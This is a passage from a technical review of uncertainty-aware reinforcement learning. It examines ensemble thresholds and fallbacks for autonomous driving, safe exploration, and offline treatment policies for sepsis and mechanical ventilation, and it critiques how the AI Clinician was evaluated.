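$$c_v(s,a)=\frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\bar Q(s,a)}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest mean value estimate among those whose ratio of standard deviation to mean is below 0.2. Suppose going first has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.27, while giving way has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The ratios are 0.30 and 0.05, so the car gives way. If no action has a ratio below 0.2, the agent falls back on giving way with stronger braking.

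### Setting the threshold

Hoel and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 by observing the trained agent in 100 test episodes with familiar traffic. The ratio for the chosen actions averaged 0.04, and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so this threshold accepts nearly all familiar decisions. The margin above 0.15 is useful because an episode can contain 80 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of rejection, 55% of full-length episodes would include at least one rejection.

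Testing a threshold on familiar traffic measures how many false alarms it will cause, but not how many dangers it will miss. Hoel and colleagues left a more systematic way of choosing the threshold to future work. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on controlling power grids, uses held-out states where the deployed policy does clearly worse than a reference policy. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these states have uncertainty below it and are missed. With 200 such states and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold would be close to the tenth-lowest uncertainty. This method requires a good reference policy and examples of failure, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

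Another option is to convert the uncertainty into a probability of failure. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) did this for simulated cars, using dropout instead of an ensemble. On 10,000 new maps, the predicted failure rates differed from the observed ones by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The failure rate was 1% in the least uncertain tenth of episodes and 15% in the most uncertain tenth. Even a fallback used only in the most uncertain tenth would interrupt almost six successful episodes for every failure.

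### Familiar traffic and faster traffic

In the intersection study, the trained ensemble had occasional collisions in the 100 test episodes, and applying the threshold removed all of them. Before one collision, the ratio rose sharply as the agent made its mistake, early enough for the fallback to stop the car. With no collisions in 100 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and the threshold came from the same episodes.

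Hoel and colleagues then set the other cars' speed to fixed values between 10 and 20 m/s. The threshold prevented most collisions, and the agent needed the fallback more often at higher speeds. In one case with a car at 20 m/s, both DQN and the ensemble's mean predicted that the agent would get across first. The ratio rose above 0.2 for every action as the agent neared the last point where it could still stop.

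This result is more encouraging than the one with uncooperative pedestrians in the previous section, probably because speed is one of the network's inputs and no car in training drove at 20 m/s. A driver who approaches at a normal speed and then fails to stop would be harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

### The highway study

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) applied the same rule to a 16-metre truck on a three-lane, one-way highway. The ratio settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, and they set the threshold at 0.02. They then put the truck in situations that its training had not included.

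With oncoming traffic, the ratio was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. DQN braked too late and hit it. Keeping speed also had the highest mean value in the ensemble, but the ratio rose above the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range. The truck then braked at 4 m/s², a rate that stops it from 25 m/s in 78 metres.

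In a third test, a car came from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. DQN changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's mean value was also highest for the lane change, but that action's ratio was above 0.025, while gentle braking in the current lane had a ratio of about 0.015. The truck therefore stayed in its lane until the car had passed, without needing the fallback. This result was sensitive to the threshold, since 0.01 would have rejected both actions and 0.03 might have allowed the lane change. These tests are individual demonstrations, so they do not give a collision rate.

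### The trouble with dividing by the mean

If the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.036, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.04 when the mean value is 0.9 and 0.72 when the mean is 0.05. The first action passes a threshold of 0.2 and the second fails it, although the ensemble members disagree equally about both. In the intersection study, a mean near zero can indicate that success and a collision are about equally likely. The ratio may therefore rise before a collision because the expected value is falling, and a single network could detect that fall without any measure of uncertainty.

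A negative mean causes a worse problem. As the formula is written, an action with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a ratio of −0.6, which is below the 0.2 threshold, so the agent could choose it instead of the fallback. Using the absolute value of the mean would fix the sign, but ratios would still be inflated when the mean is near zero.

The ratio also depends on arbitrary features of the reward. The truck receives up to 1 point per second, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its Q-values can approach 100. For a Q-value of 100, a threshold of 0.02 allows a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding an extra point per second to the reward would roughly halve the ratios, even if the members disagreed as much as before. A threshold therefore cannot be reused with a different reward design.

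### Is it the uncertainty or the brakes?

In the intersection study, the fallback can immediately brake at up to 10 m/s². The agent's ordinary actions can reach only 5 m/s² and take a second to build up to it. From 10 m/s, the fallback can stop the car in 5 metres, while ordinary braking takes about 15. The DQN baseline did not have the stronger brakes, so it may have been unable to avoid some of the collisions that the fallback prevented. The highway study is fairer in this respect because hard braking was one of the ordinary actions, which DQN could also use.

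Four comparisons would help isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate. The highway study made only the first, and the intersection study made none of them:

- Give DQN and the plain ensemble the fallback's full braking power as an ordinary action.
- Trigger the same fallback when the mean Q-value is low, with a cutoff that triggers it equally often.
- Trigger it equally often at random moments.
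- Use the standard deviation alone instead of the ratio.

Each version should be judged on both collisions and delays, because a car can avoid every collision at an intersection by never entering it. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) studied a driving planner that scores thousands of possible paths. They replaced its uncertain plans with cautious ones, testing four measures of uncertainty. The share of plans without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to between 99.1% and 99.7%, depending on the measure, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13.

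Their best measure detected 62.8% of the planner's failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Because failures were uncommon, an alarm that never went off would have been correct for 84.4% of frames. These figures imply that the measure flagged about 30% of frames, too few to explain such a large loss of progress, so the fallback must have been active much more often in the driving test.

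The method also assumes that a safe fallback exists. Braking in lane does not help if an oncoming vehicle is in the same lane, and stopping halfway across an intersection can cause a collision. A threshold on disagreement does not check whether the fallback is safe, whereas the race car controller of Wendl and colleagues at least estimates whether its safe policy can still keep the expected cost within the budget.

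### Separate thresholds for chance and ignorance

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, replaced the ratio with two thresholds. Each of their ten networks learns the whole distribution of returns, in the form of quantiles: $Z_{k,\tau}$ is member $k$'s estimate of the return that a fraction τ of outcomes fall below. The agent trusts an action if

$$\operatorname{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb E_k Z_{k,\tau}\big]<\sigma_a^2\quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\mathbb E_\tau Z_{k,\tau}\big]<\sigma_e^2$$

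The first condition limits aleatoric uncertainty and the second limits epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every member predicts a 90% chance of a return of 10 and a 10% chance of a return of −10. The mean is 8, the aleatoric standard deviation is 6, and the epistemic standard deviation is 0. If instead half the members predict a return of 10 with certainty and the other half predict 6 with certainty, the mean is still 8, but the aleatoric standard deviation is 0 and the epistemic standard deviation is 2.

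The fallback is also more careful, stopping the vehicle, a 12-metre truck, only if it can stop before the intersection and otherwise following the agent's own choice. This avoids stopping in the intersection, but leaves the truck without a fallback once it can no longer stop in time.

The table shows results for a busy intersection with obstructed views, over 1,000 test episodes for each of five trained agents.

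| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile ensemble, no thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| $\sigma_a=2.0$ | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| $\sigma_a=1.5$ | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| $\sigma_a=1.0$ | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| $\sigma_a=1.5$ and $\sigma_e=1.0$ | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Lowering $\sigma_a$ from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the last collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding the epistemic threshold instead also removed them, and added less than 2 seconds. Because the fallback was the same in both cases, this is the best evidence in these studies that ensemble disagreement has a benefit of its own, although the evidence rests on only about three collisions per thousand episodes.

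When Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of crossing traffic from 15 to 25 m/s, a version of the agent without quantiles had many more collisions. A strict threshold on epistemic uncertainty reduced them almost to zero, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting. The prior scale and the number of ensemble members made little difference in familiar traffic, but both had to be large enough for the agent to recognise dangerous speeds, so performance in familiar traffic is a poor guide to choosing them.

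Estimating the aleatoric risk does not make an agent cautious. At an intersection with little traffic, an agent using a quantile network without an ensemble predicted the chance of a collision but still drove through at full speed, and it crashed in 10.8% of episodes. With a reward of +10 for crossing, −10 for a collision and a discount factor of 0.95 per second, crossing in 16 seconds at that crash rate gives an expected return of about 3.4, compared with about 2.9 for a safe crossing in 24 seconds. Training the network to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes reduced the collision rate to 0.1% and raised the crossing time to 24 seconds.

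Measuring risk by variance also treats unexpectedly good outcomes as risky. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty only among the worst outcomes. It uses its uncertainty estimates to regulate expert advice during training.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also look only at the worst outcomes. They object that fixed thresholds for a backup policy depend too much on manual choices. Their controller corrects every action with a safety filter that keeps the car away from other vehicles. The filter tightens as uncertainty rises and loosens as it falls. In simulated intersections, the car succeeded in 92.3% of episodes, committed a safety violation in 4.5% and got stuck in 3.2%. Recovery RL, a baseline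 that switches to a recovery policy at a threshold, got stuck in 42%. That baseline had only standard value estimates, so the comparison does not show how often a threshold on ensemble disagreement would leave the car stuck. The adjustable filter could loosen when it should tighten if disagreement falls while errors rise, as on the slippery floor in the previous section.

### Exploring within a cost limit

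The agents above use their thresholds only after training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to limit the harm an agent does during training. Their method, COX-Q, estimates future rewards and future safety costs separately, with five quantile networks for each. It explores by shifting the policy's usual action in a direction that looks promising under an optimistic reading of uncertain estimates.

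If the expected cost is below the limit, this direction depends only on the reward. Above the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward. For example, if turning and accelerating both look rewarding but accelerating raises the cost, the agent explores different steering without accelerating.

COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. If the cost limit is $d$, the average cost estimate is $\bar Q_c$, and the cost rises by $s$ for each unit of the shift, the largest allowed shift is

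$$\eta^*=\min\left(\eta_{\max},\ \frac{d-\bar Q_c}{s}\right)$$

With a limit of 10, an estimated cost of 7 and $s=2$, the shift is at most 1.5 units. If the estimate already exceeds the limit and the shift would raise it further, the shift is zero.

In the driving tests, each collision or departure from the road carried a 10-point penalty. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates without optimistic exploration, and with a version of ORAC, the method from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Training accidents include departures from the road. The test figures are counts from 2,000 episodes.

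| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Training accidents | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Training accidents | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Training accidents | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
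| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many training accidents as ORAC and almost no timeouts. CAL had the fewest training accidents in all three scenarios, but COX-Q's final policy had about half as many collisions as CAL's when overtaking. The differences at the intersection and T-junction are less certain, because Li and colleagues trained each method only once and the counts are small.

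The driving tests also do not show that COX-Q can stay within a cost limit. Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 per episode so that the car would exceed it throughout training, and they switched off the part of the method that adjusts the maximum shift in response to recent costs. The final policies had accident costs of between 0.07 and 0.5 points per test episode, at least seven times the limit. In simpler tasks, where robots had to stay below a speed limit, COX-Q kept training costs close to the cost limit.

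The cap on the shift uses the average cost estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty. If the networks have been trained on too few accidents, that average can be too low and the cap will allow dangerous actions. This happened early in training on navigation tasks, where costs were rare. Li and colleagues name the reliability of the uncertainty estimates as the method's main limitation. They suggest adding randomized prior functions, because COX-Q pools the quantiles of all its networks during training, which may make the networks too similar in unfamiliar situations.

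## Recommending treatments from hospital records

In intensive care, withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving too much of it. A treatment policy therefore has no safe default when the best action is uncertain, whereas a self-driving car can usually brake.

Much of the research on learned treatment rules concerns sepsis. Doctors give septic patients fluids, which increase the volume of blood, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Both raise blood pressure, but too much fluid can lead to respiratory failure, and high doses of vasopressors are associated with heart problems. In their report of a trial in emergency departments, Peake and Macdonald (2026) write that the best early treatment for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, is unknown. According to *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), randomised trials have found no difference in outcomes between generous and sparing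 use of fluids. If the right dose varies from patient to patient, hospital records might show which dose each patient needs.

### Sepsis as a decision problem

The main methods for adding uncertainty estimates to sepsis treatment recommendations come from three papers: *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021), *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), and *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020). All three used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, but they set up the problem differently.

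| | Resampled tables (Liu) | Ensemble with circulation model (Nanayakkara) | Expert-supervised learning (Sonabend-W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient state | one of 200 groups | 41 numbers | one of 1,000 groups |
| Fluid and vasopressor combinations | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| Time step | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Reward | +1 for discharge, −1 for death | ±15 at the end, small changes for organ function | organ-function score at every step |

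The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. Liu and colleagues include the previous 12 hours of treatment, because a normal blood pressure is less reassuring in a patient who needs a high dose of vasopressor to maintain it. Their state still omits anything a doctor notices but nobody records.

The actions omit antibiotics, steroids and other treatments that doctors adjust at the same time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, learn a separate steroid policy with 24-hour steps. Grouping doses into categories also loses detail. Liu and colleagues' top fluid category covers anything over 960 ml in four hours, so one litre and four litres count as the same treatment.

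Long time steps can make cause and effect appear reversed. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the second hour of a four-hour window and the doctor responds with a vasopressor, the data pair the drug with the patient's healthier state at the start of the window, so the drug appears to precede the collapse. Nanayakkara and colleagues use one-hour steps to match clinical practice more closely. But a single hour's choice makes little difference to a fairly stable patient, since the next hour's choice can correct it, so the method has to detect very small differences in value.

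A reward for survival doesn't account for disability or side effects, and it is given only once per stay. Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding each fall in a patient's predicted risk of death, which reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 ml per four hours. Rewarding improvements in an organ-function score gives more frequent feedback, but a policy could improve the score without saving more lives.

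### Several options instead of one

Liu and colleagues had 335,703 recorded transitions from 21,189 stays, an average of 56 for each combination of state and action. Their method produces a list of acceptable treatments:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's transitions together.
2. Learn a table of Q-values from the resampled patients. Repeat 100 times.
3. In each state, recommend the action with the highest value.
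4. Compare the 100 values of every other action with those of the recommended one, using a rank test. Reject actions whose values are lower at 99% confidence, after a correction for multiple comparisons.
5. Accept the remaining actions, and mark those that never occur in that state as unobserved.

Four hours after admission, the recommendation for one patient was 500 to 960 ml of fluid over the next four hours and no vasopressor. The doctor would see this recommendation alongside the accepted, rejected and unobserved alternatives. A table with 6,000 entries takes only a few minutes to fit, which made it practical to use 100 resamples.

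The method rejected 69.9% of the treatments that doctors had actually given. That figure probably overstates the evidence against them, because the rank test detects any systematic difference between two sets of resampled values, and with enough resamples even a tiny difference becomes significant. Suppose the resampled values of two treatments average 0.58 and 0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they vary independently, the second treatment has the higher value in 29% of resamples, so the data hardly distinguish them. But a rank test on 100 values of each would typically give a p-value of about one in ten million. A better rule would count how often each treatment has the higher value, which in this example would keep both on the list.

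### Why the estimates favour too little treatment

Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem in the learned policies, a bias against aggressive treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If a state groups together patients whose illnesses differ in severity, the treatment appears to cause the deaths.

Suppose a state contains 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases that the recorded measurements do not distinguish, and that a vasopressor has no effect on the mild cases but reduces deaths among the severe ones from 60% to 40%.

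| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Severe | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Together | 1,100 | 380 (35%) | 900 | 140 (16%) |

A learner given only the bottom row will recommend withholding the drug, even though mortality would be 25% if everyone received it and 35% if no one did.

Bootstrapping does not reveal the error, because every resample comes from the same patients and preserves the link between severity and treatment. The 90% intervals for mortality are narrow, at about 32% to 37% with the drug and 14% to 18% without it, but neither contains the true value. With 100 times as many patients, the intervals would be ten times narrower and centred on the same wrong numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot detect biases in the training data.

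Their remedy is to group patients by the measurements that matter most. They use canonical correlation analysis to find weighted combinations of measurements that correlate strongly with treatment, clinical diagnosis and death, then group patients by the top five combinations. To check the result, they looked at states that included patients with and without septic shock. If doctors give very different doses to those with shock and those without, the doctors must be using information that the state lacks. The doses were much more similar after the regrouping.

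Some bias probably remains. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of giving every patient the minimum fluid and no vasopressor was not significantly different from that of the doctors' policy. Withholding vasopressors from everyone in septic shock is unlikely to do so little harm. Regrouping also cannot help when the sign of severity was never recorded.

### A Q-ensemble joined to a model of the circulation

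Nanayakkara and colleagues try to recover part of the missing state from physiology. A neural network reads the patient's history and estimates quantities that the monitors do not show, including the volume of blood per heartbeat $SV$ and the resistance of the blood vessels $R$. Fixed equations then convert these into observable pressures. With heart rate $F$ in beats per minute, the mean pressure is

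$$P=\frac{SV\cdot F\cdot R}{60}$$

Training adjusts the network until the calculated pressures match the recorded ones. It also randomly sets part of the input to zero, which forces the network to use the patient's history instead of copying the latest reading.

Patients with the same blood pressure can need different treatments if their hidden quantities differ. At 80 beats per minute, a volume of 70 ml with a resistance of 0.6 gives a pressure of 56 mmHg, and so does a volume of 42 ml with a resistance of 1.0. The first patient has widened vessels and may need a vasopressor, while the second may need fluid. The systolic and diastolic pressures may not distinguish them either, because the equations give both patients identical values if the second one's arteries are stiffer by the same factor as their resistance is higher. The paper acknowledges that the equations cannot identify every quantity,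 so the distinction depends on what the network infers from the patient's history.

The estimated quantities become part of the state for a Q-network that predicts a distribution of returns for each action. The researchers train 25 more such networks on resampled datasets and define the uncertainty $u(s,a)$ as the average divergence between a network's predicted distribution and the ensemble's. They then choose the action with the highest preference score:

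$$\beta\,\text{softmax}(\hat Q(s,a))+(1-\beta)\,G(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The softmax function converts the Q-values into positive numbers that sum to 1. $G(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a past doctor would have chosen the action. The user sets how much confidence to place in the learned values (β) and how heavily to penalize uncertainty (λ).

Suppose an unusual treatment has a softmax value of 0.30, a doctor probability of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and the usual treatment has values of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.02. With β at 0.9 and no uncertainty penalty, the unusual treatment scores 0.28 and the usual one 0.185. Setting the penalty weight λ to 2 reduces these scores to 0.08 and 0.145, so the usual treatment now scores higher.

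The score only compares actions, so it always produces a recommendation. If all nine actions are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is a weakness of the score for the sickest patients, whose condition is rare in the data and for whom the networks' uncertainty tended to rise. The size of $u$ also needs careful interpretation, because each resampled dataset was substantially smaller than the full one, which exaggerates the variation, and the paper reports no coverage test.

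The ensemble consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, but doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families sometimes decide to stop treatment, and that the training data did not include these decisions. The data would then show untreated patients dying soon afterwards, making it look more harmful to withhold the drug than it is. This bias is opposite to the one Liu and colleagues found.

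Requiring a larger share of the networks to agree before recommending a vasopressor gave similar results, so the recommendation does not depend on a few networks. However, all the networks learned from records missing the same information and received the same estimates of the patient's circulation, so they could share the same errors.

### Departing from the doctor only after a test

Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL) keeps the doctors' usual treatment unless the data give strong evidence for another. Sonabend-W and colleagues use posterior sampling, as in PSRL, but with a fixed dataset:

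1. Draw many complete Markov decision processes from the posterior.
2. Starting from the last time step, find the best action in each of half the draws and take a majority vote. The winner is the candidate.
3. In the other half, count how often the candidate is worse than the doctors' most common action in that state.
4. Use the candidate if this share is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05. Otherwise, keep the doctors' action.

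If the candidate is worse in 3% of the draws, ESRL adopts it at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01. α is easier to interpret than the weights in a preference score because, if the model and prior are right, the chance that a given departure is no improvement is below α. ESRL uses separate draws in steps 2 and 3 so that it does not both select and approve a treatment because of the same lucky draw. This does not protect against luck in the records, since every draw depends on them.

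The sepsis data had 12,991 episodes of ten steps each. The 80% used for training provided only about four transitions for each combination of state and action. ESRL hardly departed from the doctors' policy at any of the three levels tested (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). On the test patients, its estimated value was close to the doctors', while ordinary DQN and an ensemble that averaged its networks had lower estimates. Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that these data do not support an improvement on the doctors' policy.

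A system that nearly always recommends the usual treatment is of limited use, though its value estimates may still help. In one rarely seen state, the distributions of estimated value for all the treatments shown overlapped almost completely. A doctor who knew this could choose the treatment with the fewest side effects.

The test does not protect against the bias from severity. In the invented example, most patients receive the drug, so it is the usual treatment. Mortality differs between the two columns by about ten standard errors, so ESRL would withhold the drug at any reasonable α. The evidence appears this strong because the test treats the 2,000 patients as comparable, which they are not.

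### Ventilator settings

Recent work applies similar ideas to mechanical ventilation, where excessive pressure can injure the lungs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduce Transformer-based Conservative Q-Learning (T-CQL). It chooses among 13,440 combinations of five settings, using records from 11,585 patients. A transformer, a network suited to sequences, reads the patient's recent history and estimates the Q-values. The weight of the CQL penalty on unlogged actions varies with an uncertainty $u$:

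$$\alpha(s)=\alpha_0\,e^{\beta u(s)}$$

The uncertainty $u$ comes from a second output of the same network, not from an ensemble. This output gives one number for each time step in the history, and $u$ is the variance of those numbers. It could therefore be high for a patient with a common condition that changes quickly and low for a stable patient with a very rare condition. Training can also reduce the loss by making $u$ zero everywhere, whether or not the value estimates are reliable, because the objective multiplies $e^{\beta u}$ by a penalty that is never negative, and no other term contains $u$.

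The researchers tested the policies on 98 digital twins, which are simulated patients based on hospital data. The table compares the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation with how often each policy kept blood gases and airway pressure within safe limits.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Within safe limits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
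| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

CQL had a much higher estimated value than the doctors but stayed within the limits less often than they did. T-CQL did best on both measures, but it stayed within the limits less than half the time, and its advantage over the doctors in the simulation was equivalent to four patients out of 98.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) uses conformal prediction to restrict the choice of ventilator settings. Its method, ConformalDQN, estimates how likely a doctor would be to choose each of 343 combinations of settings. It discards those below a calibrated threshold and picks the one with the highest Q-value from the rest. Conformal prediction guarantees that the remaining combinations include the doctor's actual choice a stated share of the time, but it guarantees nothing about the patient's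 outcome.

If no combination passes the threshold, ConformalDQN picks the one with the highest Q-value among all 343, so the restriction can disappear for the patients who most need it. Suppose the threshold is a probability of 2%, and a patient is so unusual that the network spreads its probabilities evenly. Each combination then gets about 0.3%, and none passes.

An ensemble does not necessarily keep a ventilation policy close to the data either. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on records from 12,572 patients. A version of EDAC, the ensemble method with diversified gradients, had the highest estimated value (−3.02, compared with −8.83 for the doctors) but chose the settings least like those in the data. A version of IQL had an estimated value of −6.90 and stayed far closer to the data, and the researchers thought doctors were more likely to adopt it.

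### From records to the bedside

So far, ensemble uncertainty appears to be used mostly in retrospective studies. IntelliLung is now in a prospective study, but Yousuf and colleagues left measuring its confidence to future work. The registry entry in Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* describes an observational study of 530 patients at five hospitals, due to finish in December 2027. The study mainly measures how closely the staff's settings match the system's recommendations. High agreement would suggest that doctors find the system acceptable, but it wouldn't show that the system helps patients. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* also describes a bedside study of the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system, in four British intensive-care units.

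Other recent results compare patients whose care matched a learned policy with patients whose care did not. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a ventilation system that learned from records and doctors' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in one hospital group and 3.1 more in another. Nobody had assigned them to that care, so the comparison would favour the system if patients who were easier to treat were more likely to receive the settings it recommends. The researchers weighted the patients to make the groups comparable, but weighting can only account for recorded differences.

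A policy for vasopressin, a second vasopressor, faces the same difficulty. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* reports that the learned rule recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%, and that mortality was lower when care followed the rule. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock*, in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not reduce mortality. This is a reason to doubt the size of the apparent benefit, but it does not refute the rule, which sets the timing for each patient rather than starting the drug earlier for everyone.

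### Deferring, listing options or imitating

A system that is unsure can withhold its recommendation, show several options, or fall back on what past doctors usually did. ESRL falls back on past practice, and a low β in the preference score has a similar effect. Falling back on past practice differs from deferring to the doctor in the room. In the invented example, the usual treatment is the vasopressor, so a system that imitates past practice would recommend it even for a mild case. Doctors withheld it in four out of five mild cases because they could see a difference that the records omit.

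Past practice also goes out of date. The MIMIC-III records end in 2012. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), contains 129 statements, 46 of them on matters that earlier versions did not address.

Liu and colleagues list options, which leaves the choice with the doctor. A sound test would give a longer list when the evidence is weaker. A list also preserves information that a single recommendation loses. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles train sepsis policies with methods that include ensembles, then convert the policies into short decision trees that a doctor can read. A tree that copies only the chosen treatments would not show where the networks in an ensemble disagreed. However, a list can do harm when it marks a life-saving drug as rejected. Yousuf and colleagues warn that even an advisory system may bias doctors'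 decisions.

A system truly defers to the doctor only when it shows no recommendation. *IntelliLung*, by Huhle, Koch and colleagues, describes an interface that lets doctors accept or reject every suggestion, but a doctor who has already seen a suggestion may find it hard to ignore. In a more cautious design, the doctor would enter a planned treatment first. The system would then show a recommendation only if another treatment did better in, say, 95% of resamples and the records included enough similar patients who had received it.

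Such a rule is hardest to apply when doctors gave similar patients different treatments. ESRL departs from usual practice most readily there, because the data support both treatments. Sonabend-W and colleagues interpret this variation as a lack of consensus among doctors, while Liu and colleagues treat differences in dose between identifiable groups within a state as a sign that the state omits something doctors use. If the doctors disagreed, the records resemble an experiment and can show which treatment is better. If they were responding to something unrecorded, the system should defer. The width of the interval does not help distinguish the two situations.

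## Evaluating a treatment policy before it reaches patients

The AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, is the best-known attempt to show from hospital records that a learned policy would save lives. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its treatments were on average reliably better than the doctors' own. They based that claim on weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. Many later studies of treatment policies have the same weaknesses as this evaluation.

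### How the AI Clinician got its score

Komorowski and colleagues divided 17,083 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III into 4-hour steps. They sorted patients into 750 states and allowed 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. They built a model by counting what followed each treatment in each state, then solved it to get a policy.

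The researchers trained the AI Clinician's policy on four fifths of the stays and estimated its value on the rest, using bootstrapping to put confidence bounds on the estimate. They repeated this with 500 random splits and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. That lower bound was above the upper bound for the doctors' treatment decisions. They then tested the policy on 79,073 stays in 128 other hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome. Over 2,000 resamples, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

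Choosing the policy with the highest of 500 lower bounds favors policies whose bounds are too high by chance. Even a correctly calibrated 95% lower bound exceeds the true value 5% of the time, so about 25 of the 500 would be too high. Testing the chosen policy on data from other hospitals guards against these chance errors, but not against an error that the estimator repeats in every dataset.

Converting the two values into death rates suggests that there was such an error. Stays in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps, over which discounting reduces a survivor's 100 points to about 88. On that scale, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, or 8% without discounting. For the 2% figure to be right, changing the doses of two drugs would have had to prevent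 nearly nine in ten deaths, yet according to the paper, every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis mortality with a new treatment had failed.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Raghu and colleagues had found the same for their deep Q-network in moderately ill patients, but not in the sickest, for whom they advised against relying on the policy. Even a clear pattern of this kind is weak evidence for a policy. Because sicker patients receive larger doses, deaths would also be more common far from the recommended dose if a rule recommended a typical dose to everyone.

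*AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* gave the public the stronger claim that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody could have checked that figure against outcomes, because a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment given.

### The critics and the reply

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that when weighted importance sampling is used to evaluate the zero-drug policy, it discards patients who received a drug, leaving only the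 healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. In the test hospitals, it would have given the drug 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%.

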